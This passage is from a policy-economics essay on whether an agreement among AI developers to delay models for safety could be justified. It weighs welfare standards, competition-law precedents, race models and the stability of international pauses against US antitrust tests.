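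Measuring the risk is harder still. Gan notes that inspectors enforcing a complete pause would check that no computing power trains or improves models. To enforce a ceiling on risk, they would have to assess the danger itself. A year without a catastrophe would hardly help them distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, because the probability of such a year is 89% in the first case and 99% in the second. Nuclear engineers can estimate accident risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI assessors have no equivalent. Experts who differ more than a hundredfold about the risk this century are also unlikely to agree about next month's.

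Assessors would also need access to the models. According to Outlook India, Anthropic disclosed shortly before Hubinger's warning that it had not given Claude Mythos 5.1, then its latest model, to security organizations outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. A regulator who doubts that anyone can measure the risk could instead limit how developers use their computing power. Inspectors can check compliance with such limits more easily, but the risk would then depend on how well safety research works.

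## Whose gains count: consumer welfare, total welfare and harm to outsiders

The calculations so far have counted gains and losses for every American. A competition authority judging the same delay might count far fewer people. Competition law restricts agreements between rival companies because rivals who cooperate can raise prices or hold back better products, and many authorities judge such agreements mainly by their effect on customers. In the running example, 290 million of the 340 million Americans whom the delay would protect are not customers, so whether the delay passes depends on whom the authority counts.

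### Four ways to draw up the account

The narrowest account, which is the usual form of the consumer welfare standard, includes only the buyers in the market where the companies stop competing. A wider account adds the sellers, a third adds everyone else alive whom the agreement affects, and the widest adds people who may live later.

| Who counts | Gain in safety | Cost of the delay | Net result |
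|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers (50 million customers) | $500 billion | $600 billion | −$100 billion |
| Buyers and sellers | $500 billion | $1 trillion | −$500 billion |
| Everyone alive (340 million Americans) | $3.4 trillion | $1 trillion | +$2.4 trillion |
| Everyone alive and 34 billion future Americans | $343 trillion | $1 trillion | +$342 trillion |

The second row leaves out the developers' own safety, which is worth only about $4 billion. The third row's total would be larger if it included people in other countries. In the fourth, each future life is worth $10 million, with no discounting. Someone with a strict person-affecting view would use the third row instead.

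The delay comes close to breaking even for buyers. With the same total loss of service, it would break even if there were 60 million buyers instead of 50 million, or if it cut the risk by 0.12 percentage points instead of 0.1. If every American were a buyer, the buyers' gain in safety would be the full $3.4 trillion.

Counting sellers as well as buyers usually makes a restriction on competition look better, because much of what buyers lose through higher prices goes to the sellers and cancels out. In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson calculated that a merger that raised prices by 20% could still increase total welfare if it cut costs by as little as 4%, according to the OECD's *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement* (2023). The delay is unusual because both buyers and sellers lose. If the four developers also used their agreement to charge $200 billion more for existing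 models, the buyers' loss would rise from $100 billion to $300 billion, but the combined loss to buyers and sellers would stay at $500 billion, as long as nobody stopped buying.

Economists who write about competition often use "total welfare" to mean the sum of buyers' and sellers' gains in a single market, mostly for practical reasons. *Antitrust beyond Competition* (Hammer, 2000) argues that courts can analyze one market with ordinary economic tools but can't trace a restriction's effects through the whole economy. Hammer would have courts permit some restrictions that offset another failure in the same market, including a negative externality, and leave trade-offs between markets to Congress. This approach counts some effects on people other than the buyers and sellers, but not the effects on everyone.

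The legal scholar Robert Bork confused matters further in 1978 by using the name "consumer welfare standard" for an approach that also counted producers' profits. One justification was that producers are consumers too and spend their profits. Readers therefore have to check whose welfare a "consumer" or "total" standard includes.

These standards all differ from the total view in population ethics, which adds up well-being instead of dollars. An agreement that made four companies and their customers much richer but slightly raised the risk of extinction could pass a total welfare test for their market and still be disastrous on the total view.

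### What customers would pay for everyone's restraint

The $500 billion gain for buyers depends on asking them about a delay by all four developers, because each customer gets $10,000 worth of safety only if all four wait. A customer might instead be able to choose a slower, safer developer for herself while everyone else went on buying as before. If all 50 million customers contributed equally to the reduction in risk, her own choice would make her safer by an amount worth a fiftieth of a cent, and she would hardly give up $12,000 worth of service for that.

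In *The Scope and Limitations of Incorporating Externalities in Competition Analysis*, Inderst and Thomas (2022) distinguish what a buyer would pay to change her own purchase while other people's purchases stay the same (individual willingness to pay) from what she would pay for everyone to change together (collective willingness to pay). Their example is an agreement between fuel companies to replace a polluting fuel with a cleaner, more expensive one.

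As an invented example, suppose there are 50 million drivers, the clean fuel costs each of them $200 more a year, and one driver's switch is worth a thousandth of a cent to every driver. A selfish driver would not switch alone, but if everyone switched, each would pay $200 and receive $500 in benefits. When all drivers are alike, the collective measure gives the same answer as adding up everyone's gains and losses.

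Individual willingness to pay can still capture harm to others if the buyer cares about them. In the running example, each customer's share of the reduction in risk is worth $68,000 to all Americans together. She would accept her $12,000 loss if she valued other people's safety a little under a fifth as much as they do. Most people don't shop that way, but their purchases may not reflect their considered views. Inderst and Thomas point out that buyers are often hurried, poorly informed or following habit, and that many would pay more if they knew others were paying too. Surveys can give people time and information before they answer. If the answers vary with the setting, Inderst and Thomas would let an authority use the setting most favorable to sustainability where the law has made sustainability an important goal.

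They are much more reluctant to replace people's answers with what experts think well-informed people would want, even though they acknowledge that consumers may misjudge unlikely but very harmful events. They make an exception for direct threats to the consumer's own health that scientific evidence can quantify. This exception fits AI badly because, although an AI catastrophe would threaten the consumer's own life, no evidence establishes its probability.

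Inderst and Thomas also have doubts about the collective measure because it lets people vote on what others may buy, and some of those preferences deserve no weight. The economist Amartya Sen illustrated this with people who would object to others reading *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The objection is weak here, because people who don't want to be killed by someone else's AI are protecting themselves rather than meddling in others' choices.

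A bigger problem for AI is that the people who want the delay may not be the ones who lose from it. Someone who barely uses AI can value the delay at $10,000 and lose almost nothing, while a heavy user loses far more than the average $12,000. A government could use taxes to redistribute between them, but a competition authority can't. An authority may also be tempted to stretch the definition of a buyer. If it counted 10 million people who would never have bought the new models as "potential customers", the delay would break even in the calculation. Inderst and Thomas think counting such people goes beyond the traditional consumer welfare standard.

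They suggest a stricter test of whether such an agreement is necessary. If the law still permits the dirtier fuel, lawmakers may have weighed the pollution against the cost to drivers and decided to allow it, or they may have written the rules before anyone knew about the cleaner fuel. Similarly, where no law limits the release of a dangerous AI model, the developers would have to argue that lawmakers have failed to keep up, not that they considered the danger and accepted it.

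### Customers who will buy later

Customers' view of a danger may change, but by then it may be too late to act. Inderst and Thomas (2022), in *Prospective Welfare Analysis*, consider fishing companies that agree on standards to protect endangered species. Today's customers would not pay enough extra to cover the cost. Customers in ten years might, because they will know more about the damage, but if an authority blocks the agreement now, the species may be extinct by then.

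Suppose the standards add $10 a year to each customer's spending on fish. Customers value the protection at $6 a year for the first ten years and $15 a year for the next ten. They each lose $40 in the first decade and gain $50 in the second, so before discounting, the agreement passes if the authority counts both decades. Research cooperation between companies already works in a similar way, since early customers may pay higher prices while later ones get the better product.

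Concern could also fall. Inderst and Thomas cite a study that found people became less worried about the environment between 2000 and 2010. They argue that an expected fall in concern would not justify an agreement to make less sustainable products now, because companies can change their products later. This is option value again, applied to what buyers want. If people turn out to be less worried about AI next year, the developers can still release their models.

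Inderst and Thomas see their method as most useful when the result for today's customers is close, as it is here. The delay passes the buyers' test if the value customers place on the safety rises from $10,000 to more than $12,000, and a few alarming incidents might be enough to raise it that far. But the method counts only buyers, so it leaves out the other 290 million Americans. It is also hard to apply to extinction, which would leave no later customers to ask. The method can include people alive now who will buy AI later, but again, nobody can say what customers not yet born would pay to exist.

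In practice, authorities also usually look only a few years ahead, and the OECD notes that they might treat benefits in the distant future as belonging to a separate market. Protecting people alive today from a danger expected this decade could fall within those few years, but most of the $343 trillion in the widest account would not.

### Kaplow's case for counting benefits outside the market

Competition lawyers call a gain an "out-of-market benefit" if it arises outside the market in which an agreement or merger harms competition. Some authorities ignore such gains, however large. Kaplow (2026), in *Out of Market, Out of Mind*, argues that this rule would be disastrous if applied consistently.

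Suppose a chip maker buys one of a rural area's three warehouses to clear the site for a factory. Local businesses then have only two warehouses to choose from and pay more for storage, while people worldwide get better chips. An authority that looked only at the warehouse market would have to block the purchase. Nearly every valuable new activity takes workers, land or materials away from an older one, so Kaplow thinks applying this rule consistently would block much of what a market economy does well.

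He also argues that authorities should not use market boundaries to decide which benefits matter. They draw these boundaries by asking which products buyers would switch to if prices rose. Suppose one economist defines the market in the running example as the most capable AI models, with 50 million buyers, and another includes simpler AI services, with 50 million more. If the extra buyers lose little from the delay, the same delay fails under the first definition and passes under the second.

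Kaplow argues that benefits should count even when they are uncertain, because the size of an effect matters as well as its probability. For example, a drug regulator may sensibly approve a drug that certainly causes rashes but might save many lives. The $3.4 trillion figure is based on the same expected-value reasoning.

But Kaplow's argument supports the delay less than it seems to. He defends counting benefits outside the market only if an authority would count them inside it, and he suggests that safety may belong to a different regulator. He also expects that courts would refuse to let cigarette makers fix prices on the ground that higher prices reduce smoking, though he takes no position on whether they would be right. The delay looks like the cigarette case, since its benefit also comes from giving customers less of a dangerous product.

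Kaplow accepts a division of labor between agencies when each can do its own job without ignoring half the consequences. By that logic, a competition authority has good reason not to consider AI safety if another regulator can delay dangerous models. If no such regulator exists and the authority refuses to consider safety, nobody in government weighs the benefit against the cost.

### The case for leaving outsiders out

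The OECD considers the extra work for authorities the most relevant objection to counting out-of-market benefits. Companies know far more about their own plans than authorities do, and they have an incentive to exaggerate the benefits. Authorities rarely accept companies' claims even about benefits inside the market. Claims about out-of-market benefits would be more complicated, so they would take longer to check and might lead authorities to approve harmful agreements by mistake.

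Other public bodies can supply some of the missing numbers, such as the price of a tonne of pollution. For AI, a transport department can supply the value of a statistical life, but no agency has an established figure for how much a year's delay reduces the risk.

Legitimacy is also a concern. If society wants more safety than the law requires, the government can change the law, and voters can hold it responsible for the cost. When four companies agree on a delay, they decide how much safety the public should buy. An authority that approves their decision is making a political judgment, and its officials may lack both the mandate and the training to do so.

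The customers might reasonably complain that they are paying for everyone else's protection, since they end up $2,000 worse off on average. The OECD reports an answer from the debate over environmental agreements, where critics call the duty to compensate buyers a "polluter's veto". Buyers of a polluting product impose costs on their neighbors, so it seems odd that they can insist on compensation before they stop. In the running example, this duty would let the customers' net loss of $100 billion block a gain of $2.9 trillion for the people who buy nothing.

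The description fits AI customers only loosely. Their money helps fund the race, but most of them don't know that they are putting anyone at risk and have no safer product to switch to. Giving each customer a rebate of a little over $2,000 would be fairer than ignoring them or letting them block the delay. The developers, who already lose $400 billion, are unlikely to offer one, so the money would probably have to come from taxpayers, who gain the most.

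### What authorities have accepted

European practice once gave more weight to benefits for outsiders. In February 2000 the European Commission announced that it had authorized an agreement to stop making and importing washing machines that used a lot of energy. The appliance makers' association CECED had notified the agreement to the Commission. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) reports that the exemption ran until the end of 2001. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, and said this would have justified the agreement even if individual buyers had gained nothing. The delay would pass on the same reasoning, because the safety it brings to all Americans is worth more than five times what customers lose.

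The Dutch competition authority, ACM, took a narrower approach in 2013, when energy companies planned to close five old coal plants early. The plants made up about 10% of the country's generating capacity. ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* put a value on the pollution the closures would avoid each year from 2016 to 2021.

| Pollutant | Yearly reduction | Value per kilogram | Yearly benefit |
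|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1,500 tonnes | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2,000 tonnes | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 100 tonnes | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| Carbon dioxide | 4.7 million tonnes | Not counted | €0 |

The total came to about €30 million a year, or €180 million over six years. The closures would also raise wholesale electricity prices by about 0.9%, which would cost users €75 million a year, or €450 million in all. ACM concluded that the deal harmed consumers on balance.

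Leaving out carbon dioxide decided the result, because valuing the avoided emissions at a little under €10 a tonne would have covered the whole shortfall. ACM excluded them because European power companies trade a fixed number of emission permits, so another company could use the permits the Dutch plants no longer needed and emit the same amount. The savings to those other companies would mostly go to people outside the Netherlands. The same objection could be raised against a pause in AI if foreign rivals took over the work.

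Critics complained that the benefits were much larger than ACM had assumed. A board member replied in ACM's *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that the assessment was not an extensive social cost-benefit analysis and gave no opinion on whether closing the plants was socially desirable. The economics ministry had the plants closed anyway, in 2016 and 2017. Noviello and Tey (2021), in *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market*, looked at prices and pollution values afterward and concluded that ACM had probably been wrong to oppose the deal.

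The coal case is a mixed precedent for defending an AI delay. ACM valued the reduction in fine particles by its effect on health and life expectancy, although nobody could say whose lives it would lengthen. So a competition authority has already counted small reductions in the risk of death as a benefit. But pollution harms people every year, and researchers can measure how often. ACM also held that the companies had to prove their case, and that uncertainty in the forecasts could not count in their favor. It excluded wind power investments that the companies had tied to the deal, because the link was not direct enough. An AI delay would face the same difficulty if it worked by giving researchers time to make discoveries that developers then had to apply.

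ACM relied on buyers' willingness to pay when it assessed the "Chicken of Tomorrow", an agreement to replace the cheapest supermarket chicken with birds raised in better conditions. In 2015 it opposed the agreement because it found that customers would pay only 82 cents more per kilogram for chicken that would cost €1.46 more. Supermarkets later improved their chicken without the agreement. Inderst and Thomas cite ACM's review of the case to argue that good intentions don't prove that an agreement is necessary. Competition could solve the problem there because shoppers who care about chickens can buy better ones, but no customer can buy herself a lower risk of extinction. If an authority surveyed AI customers only about their own purchases, as one would for chicken, it would find almost none of the $500 billion.

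The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors allow companies to rely on collective benefits in a separate, related market only if the people who gain are substantially the same as the people whom the restriction harms, as Kaplow and the OECD report. The harmed buyers must also receive a fair share of the benefits, which the Commission takes to mean full compensation. AI customers are among the people whom the delay protects, so their own $500 billion could probably count. The other $2.9 trillion could not, and the delay would fail by $100 billion. The OECD adds that the Commission did not formally accept any such defense between 2004 and 2023, whether the benefits arose inside or outside the affected market.

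Austria went further in an amendment that took effect in September 2021. Under the text that Inderst and Thomas quote, consumers count as receiving a fair share if the improvement contributes to "an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy". Companies then don't have to show that their own customers are better off overall. But the wording doesn't mention safety, so developers would have to argue that preventing human extinction contributes to ecological sustainability, which is a strained argument. EU law would also still apply to any agreement that affected trade between member states.

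Australia's test is the most favorable to the delay. Its competition authority, the ACCC, can authorize an agreement whose benefits to the public outweigh the harm. According to the guidelines that Inderst and Thomas quote, the ACCC considers how much weight society attaches to a benefit, how many people receive it, and effects on pollution, public health and safety. In an example from the OECD, the ACCC allowed companies to pool their purchases of renewable electricity, partly because of the environmental benefits. Those companies had small market shares, so there was little harm to outweigh, whereas the four developers in the running example make up most of their market.

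Even under a broad test like Australia's, the result could depend on how the developers describe the benefit, because authorities commonly require benefits to be likely as well as verifiable. Preventing a catastrophe is a very unlikely benefit, since the delay does so in only one case out of a thousand. Cost-benefit analysis instead describes the benefit as a lower risk of death, which everyone receives as soon as the delay reduces the risk, just as Dutch residents benefit from cleaner air before anyone knows who would have fallen ill. An authority that accepted this description would still want evidence that the risk had fallen by enough to justify the cost.

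## Whether safety benefits can justify agreements between AI developers

In the running example, an agreement to delay leaves customers worse off and the country as a whole better off. To justify a real agreement between competitors on those grounds, its defenders need five premises:

1. Developers bear only part of the harm that a catastrophe would do, so each of them takes too little care.
2. Competition between developers raises the risk further.
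3. The agreement lowers the total risk and doesn't just shift it to developers who haven't signed.
4. Nothing less restrictive would work as well.
5. The gain in safety exceeds the loss from weaker competition.

### What developers would agree to on their own

Developers bear only part of the harm, since their owners and staff receive about $4 billion of the delay's $3.4 trillion benefit. But this is also a reason to doubt that they would sign a good agreement. If they cared only about their own stakes, they would accept the $400 billion cost only if the delay cut the risk by almost 10 percentage points. They would turn down a delay that cut it by 5 points, even though that would be worth $170 trillion to the country.

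Developers who ask to slow down together may believe the danger is very large, care about more than their own stakes, or expect to profit in some other way. An authority that has to approve the agreement can't easily tell which of these reasons applies.

### How racing raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that differ in skill. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

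A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has made disaster more likely for nothing. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, these effects balance at

safety = range of skill / (enmity × number of teams),

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

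With a skill range of 1 and full enmity, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when two compete and 0.25 when four do, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each of the four is less likely to win, so it suffers the consequences of its own recklessness less often, while the advantage from taking fewer precautions stays the same. Halving the enmity brings the risk with four teams back to 50%. If the four know one another's skill, the risk at full enmity is 80%, because the leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

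Adding teams doesn't always make this race more dangerous. If skill matters much more than risk-taking for winning, and each team knows only its own skill, then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which competing companies divide a fixed pool of resources and spend them on speed or safety. In the model, a larger share of the pool goes to speed when there are more companies. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though building the AI has a negative expected value for the company that succeeds.

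Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company 200, and otherwise earns its builder 100. Building it is worth −20 on average to the builder. If a rival builds it, a company faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of profit, which is worth −80 on average. Each company would prefer that nobody built the AI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather build it itself. All of them would therefore gain from an agreement not to build it.

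Developers can sometimes slow down without an enforceable contract. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it is possible only when the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge.

As an invented example, suppose that safety knowledge advances half as fast as a company that races. A year of racing raises a company's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Compared with keeping pace with safety, racing then adds 10 percentage points a year to a company's profit growth if its rival's speed stays the same. If both race, each gains only 5 points. What they do depends on the yearly risk of disaster while they are ahead of safety:

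- **Below 5%,** racing is more profitable even when both do it, so they can't sustain a safe pace.
- **Between 5% and 10%,** both would earn more at the safe pace, but neither gains by slowing down alone. They may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Above 10%,** slowing down pays even against a rival that always races, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

An agreement could help most in the middle range, where the companies mainly need to trust each other. At a 4% yearly risk, the companies would want to break the agreement, even though everyone else would find that risk intolerable.

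In Gan's model of racing developers, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures depend heavily on the reward for being first. If a head start mattered half as much, the risk with three developers would be 49%. Gan chose the size of this reward to produce an assumed pace for the race, so the model is no evidence that the reward is really that large. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants to a market can benefit from the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

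*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which two players chose in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that took them 1.5 times as far. The player who had gone further at the end won a prize. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The unsafe step also paid more in every round, and the risk of a setback applied only to winners, so the game models the pressure to catch up but not the harm to outsiders.

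In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that competition raises the risk of catastrophe, but nobody has measured by how much.

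### Rivals who do not sign

The delay in the running example is expected to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but a cut of 0.029 points would be enough to break even. Rivals outside the agreement could therefore undo about 71% of the expected cut before the delay stopped being worthwhile. The country would still gain $700 billion if they undid half of it, but would lose $320 billion if they undid 80%.

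Developers outside an agreement may slow down or speed up in response. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda told UChicago News that competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to more safety (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large relative to what each developer would keep without winning it, and by speeding up if it is relatively small. Even when rivals slow down, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers.

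Foreign developers are harder to bring into an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world.

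| | If the first country to finish can end the danger | If both countries develop AI to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| The leader alone obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

If both countries pause for only 12 months, the risk in the first column is 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, whereas a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead.

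The first column assumes that the winner can somehow stop the other country's program from causing a catastrophe. Without that assumption, the leader's pause cuts the risk by 5 percentage points instead of 51, so about 90% of the benefit disappears. If the delay in the running example lost the same share of its effect, it would fail the cost-benefit test.

In the last row, a safety rule increases the total risk. The ceiling reduces the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and gives a less careful follower time to reach the same level.

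### How long a pause can hold

Each country in a mutual pause has to know that it could respond in time if the other secretly resumed. Responding in time gets harder as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding computing power. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts two years later, it needs less than six months, even though neither country has improved its AI in the meantime.

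Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to keeping the agreement, 3.2 to cheating successfully, and 1.0 to an open race, which is the result if the other side detects the cheating in time. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% requires more intensive monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating instead of racing, and the agreement is no longer worth having. The table shows when that happens in a planned 36-month pause.

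| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

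Gan chose the values of cooperating and cheating, so the dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. The dates also change greatly when the values reflect the risks in Gan's model. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, an open race is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4. With a 25% chance, cooperation is worth less, and the pause can hold for only a few days. The AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

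Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing down together is harder for companies to sustain when one can keep a new model secret for a long time, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Companies of nearly equal strength also have little time to respond. But companies in the same country can make enforceable promises to each other and admit the same auditors, which is much harder for rival governments.

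Openness about progress helps companies that have agreed to slow down, but it may do harm without an agreement. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is less careful when it knows that a rival is close.

### Whether a law, liability or a tax could replace an agreement

A law could require the same delay as the agreement in the running example, at the same cost and with the same benefit. It would also cover a fifth developer that refused to sign. Elected officials would decide how much cost to accept for more safety, and courts could punish violations. The main advantage of an agreement is that it can start before a legislature acts, so it is more suitable as a temporary measure than as a permanent substitute for a law.

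The law would have to be well designed. In Qi's analysis of two companies choosing when to release a model, a minimum standard can produce the best outcome for society, but a compulsory waiting period makes the outcome worse. Suppose both companies would release after 12 months of work, and a regulator adds a three-month review during which they can't change the model. They would then submit it after nine months and still release it after 12, with three fewer months of work on safety.

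This result depends on freezing the model during the review. Qi also assumes that further development always makes an AI model safer. That may be true of a chatbot's errors, but in most race models the danger is that more capable systems are harder to control.

Liability works badly for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Even if courts could charge for the danger in advance, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most 0.03% of the $3.4 quadrillion loss. Liability is more useful for smaller accidents, which may have the same causes but leave survivors who can sue and courts to hear their cases.

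A tax on risk avoids the problem of collecting money after a catastrophe. At $10 million a life, the right tax is $34 trillion per percentage point of risk. If each developer in the running example is responsible for a quarter of the 0.1 points, it would owe $850 billion for refusing to delay, whereas delaying would cost it $100 billion. But if assessors estimated the risk at a tenth of its true size, the tax would be $85 billion, and the developer would pay it rather than delay. Qi adds that a tax equal to the harm doesn't remove the incentive to release first, so it works best with a minimum standard.

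Developers could also agree on safety work without limiting how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and doesn't address the speed of development.

In Gan's model, requiring three racing developers to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though they would race faster in response. A joint slowdown that delayed the final AI by at most a year would lower it to 47%, so the safety requirement achieves about three quarters of the slowdown's reduction in risk. But the model leaves out revenue from customers, so the developers in this calculation put all their remaining computing power into building stronger AI and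 none into serving customers. It is therefore unclear which measure would harm customers more.

This is the weakest of the five premises for a pause. When a government could impose a well-designed safety standard in time, developers would be justified in agreeing to slow down only if the standard left too much risk.

### When safety is cover for a cartel

Companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices, or use safety as an excuse to stop competing. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". A more charitable reading, which Bueno de Mesquita gave UChicago News, is that companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

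Developers can profit from a delay if it lets them cancel expensive projects. Suppose the four developers could save $500 billion on chips and research they had planned only to keep up with one another. They would then gain $100 billion instead of losing $400 billion. The saving frees real resources, so it would also raise the country's net gain from $2.4 trillion to $2.9 trillion. A profitable agreement can therefore benefit the country, but the developers would want this one even if it made nobody safer.

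Weaker competition may also outlast the delay. If contact between the developers permanently raised prices and reduced innovation, costing the country $150 billion a year, the $2.4 trillion gain would cover 16 years of such losses before discounting. If rivals abroad undid half of the reduction in risk, the gain would cover less than five years of losses. An agreement with a fixed end date and no discussion of prices would limit the danger to competition.

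In 2017 the economists Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel raised a different objection, that companies allowed to coordinate on sustainability may deliver less of it. In their model, companies first decide how much to invest in making their products sustainable and then compete on price or output. Buyers will pay more for a sustainable product, so each company invests partly to win customers from its rivals. When the companies choose their investments together, they lose that motive and invest less. If they instead coordinate on prices or output but still compete on sustainability, they invest more, because they earn a higher profit on each sale they win.

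Whether this applies to AI depends on the kind of safety. The table compares two hypothetical projects, each costing $50 million, for a pair of developers. The first prevents errors that customers notice, and the second reduces a risk of catastrophe that both developers share.

| Effect of one developer's project, in $ million | Fewer errors | Lower risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Higher payments from customers | 30 | 0 |
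| Business won from the other developer | 40 | 0 |
| Value of its own lower risk | 0 | 30 |
| Value of the other developer's lower risk | 0 | 30 |
| Cost | −50 | −50 |
| Result if it counts only its own gains | +20 | −20 |
| Result if the two decide together | −20 | +10 |

Competing developers would both pay to prevent errors, but an agreement would let them stop, as Schinkel and Spiegel warn. An agreement would have the opposite effect on spending to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Neither developer would pay for such a project alone, but they would agree to do it together because each would benefit from the other's work.

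The objection is therefore strong against agreements on reliability, privacy and other qualities that customers can compare. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, where a customer gains almost nothing by choosing a safer developer. Some projects both improve the qualities customers can compare and reduce catastrophic risk, and an agreement on "safety" in general might reduce work on those qualities while increasing work on catastrophic risk. An agreement that sets a minimum any developer may exceed would be better than one that fixes how much safety work each developer does.

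### Comparing the forms of cooperation

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways developers could work together, including sharing safety methods, testing one another's models, setting common standards and pausing. For each, the table adds an invented total cost, which includes the harm to competition, and the reduction in extinction risk that would justify that cost if a life is valued at $10 million.

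| Form | Expected benefit | Main harm to competition | Assumed cost | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Good methods spread quickly, and developers avoid repeating work | Developers may reveal commercial plans | $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Joint testing | Outsiders find dangers that a developer missed | Rivals learn about unreleased models | $5 billion | 1 in 680,000 |
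| Common standards | The least careful developers improve | Small companies may be unable to afford compliance | $50 billion | 1 in 68,000 |
| One-year pause | Safety research has time to catch up | Customers wait for better models, and developers stop competing on them | $1 trillion | 1 in 3,400 |

The three cheaper forms need much smaller effects to be worthwhile, and they leave developers free to compete on their products. Their benefits also depend less on trust. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is easier when a company loses little if others fail to reciprocate. A developer loses little by sharing a testing method with a rival that shares nothing in return, but it may lose its market position if it pauses while the rival keeps developing.

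Sharing safety research may lead developers to go faster because they feel safer. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan considers, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Most of the benefit remains, so the effect makes shared research less valuable but doesn't justify forbidding it.

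None of the cheaper forms gives researchers more time, which they may need if a model turns out to be dangerous just before release. Felstead's version of a pause applies only when a model crosses an agreed safety threshold. If there were a 10% chance of that, a pause that costs $1 trillion would have an expected cost of $100 billion, and it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 1 in 34,000. Joint testing would help show when a model had crossed the threshold. Setting the threshold is the hard part, because developers who count only their own losses would set it too high.

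## What competition law accepts as a justification

The delay in the running example is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans and costs $1 trillion. If the four developers agreed on it and a customer sued them, they would probably lose even if they proved both figures. Under US competition (antitrust) law, judges assess an agreement by its effect on competition, not by whether it makes the country better off. They condemn some kinds of agreement without examining their effect on competition.

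### Two tests for agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Judges usually apply one of two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

The per se rule covers agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. These are illegal whatever the companies' reasons, because they do harm so often that courts see no point in examining each one. The Justice Department can also prosecute them as crimes.

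Judges apply the rule of reason to most other agreements. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

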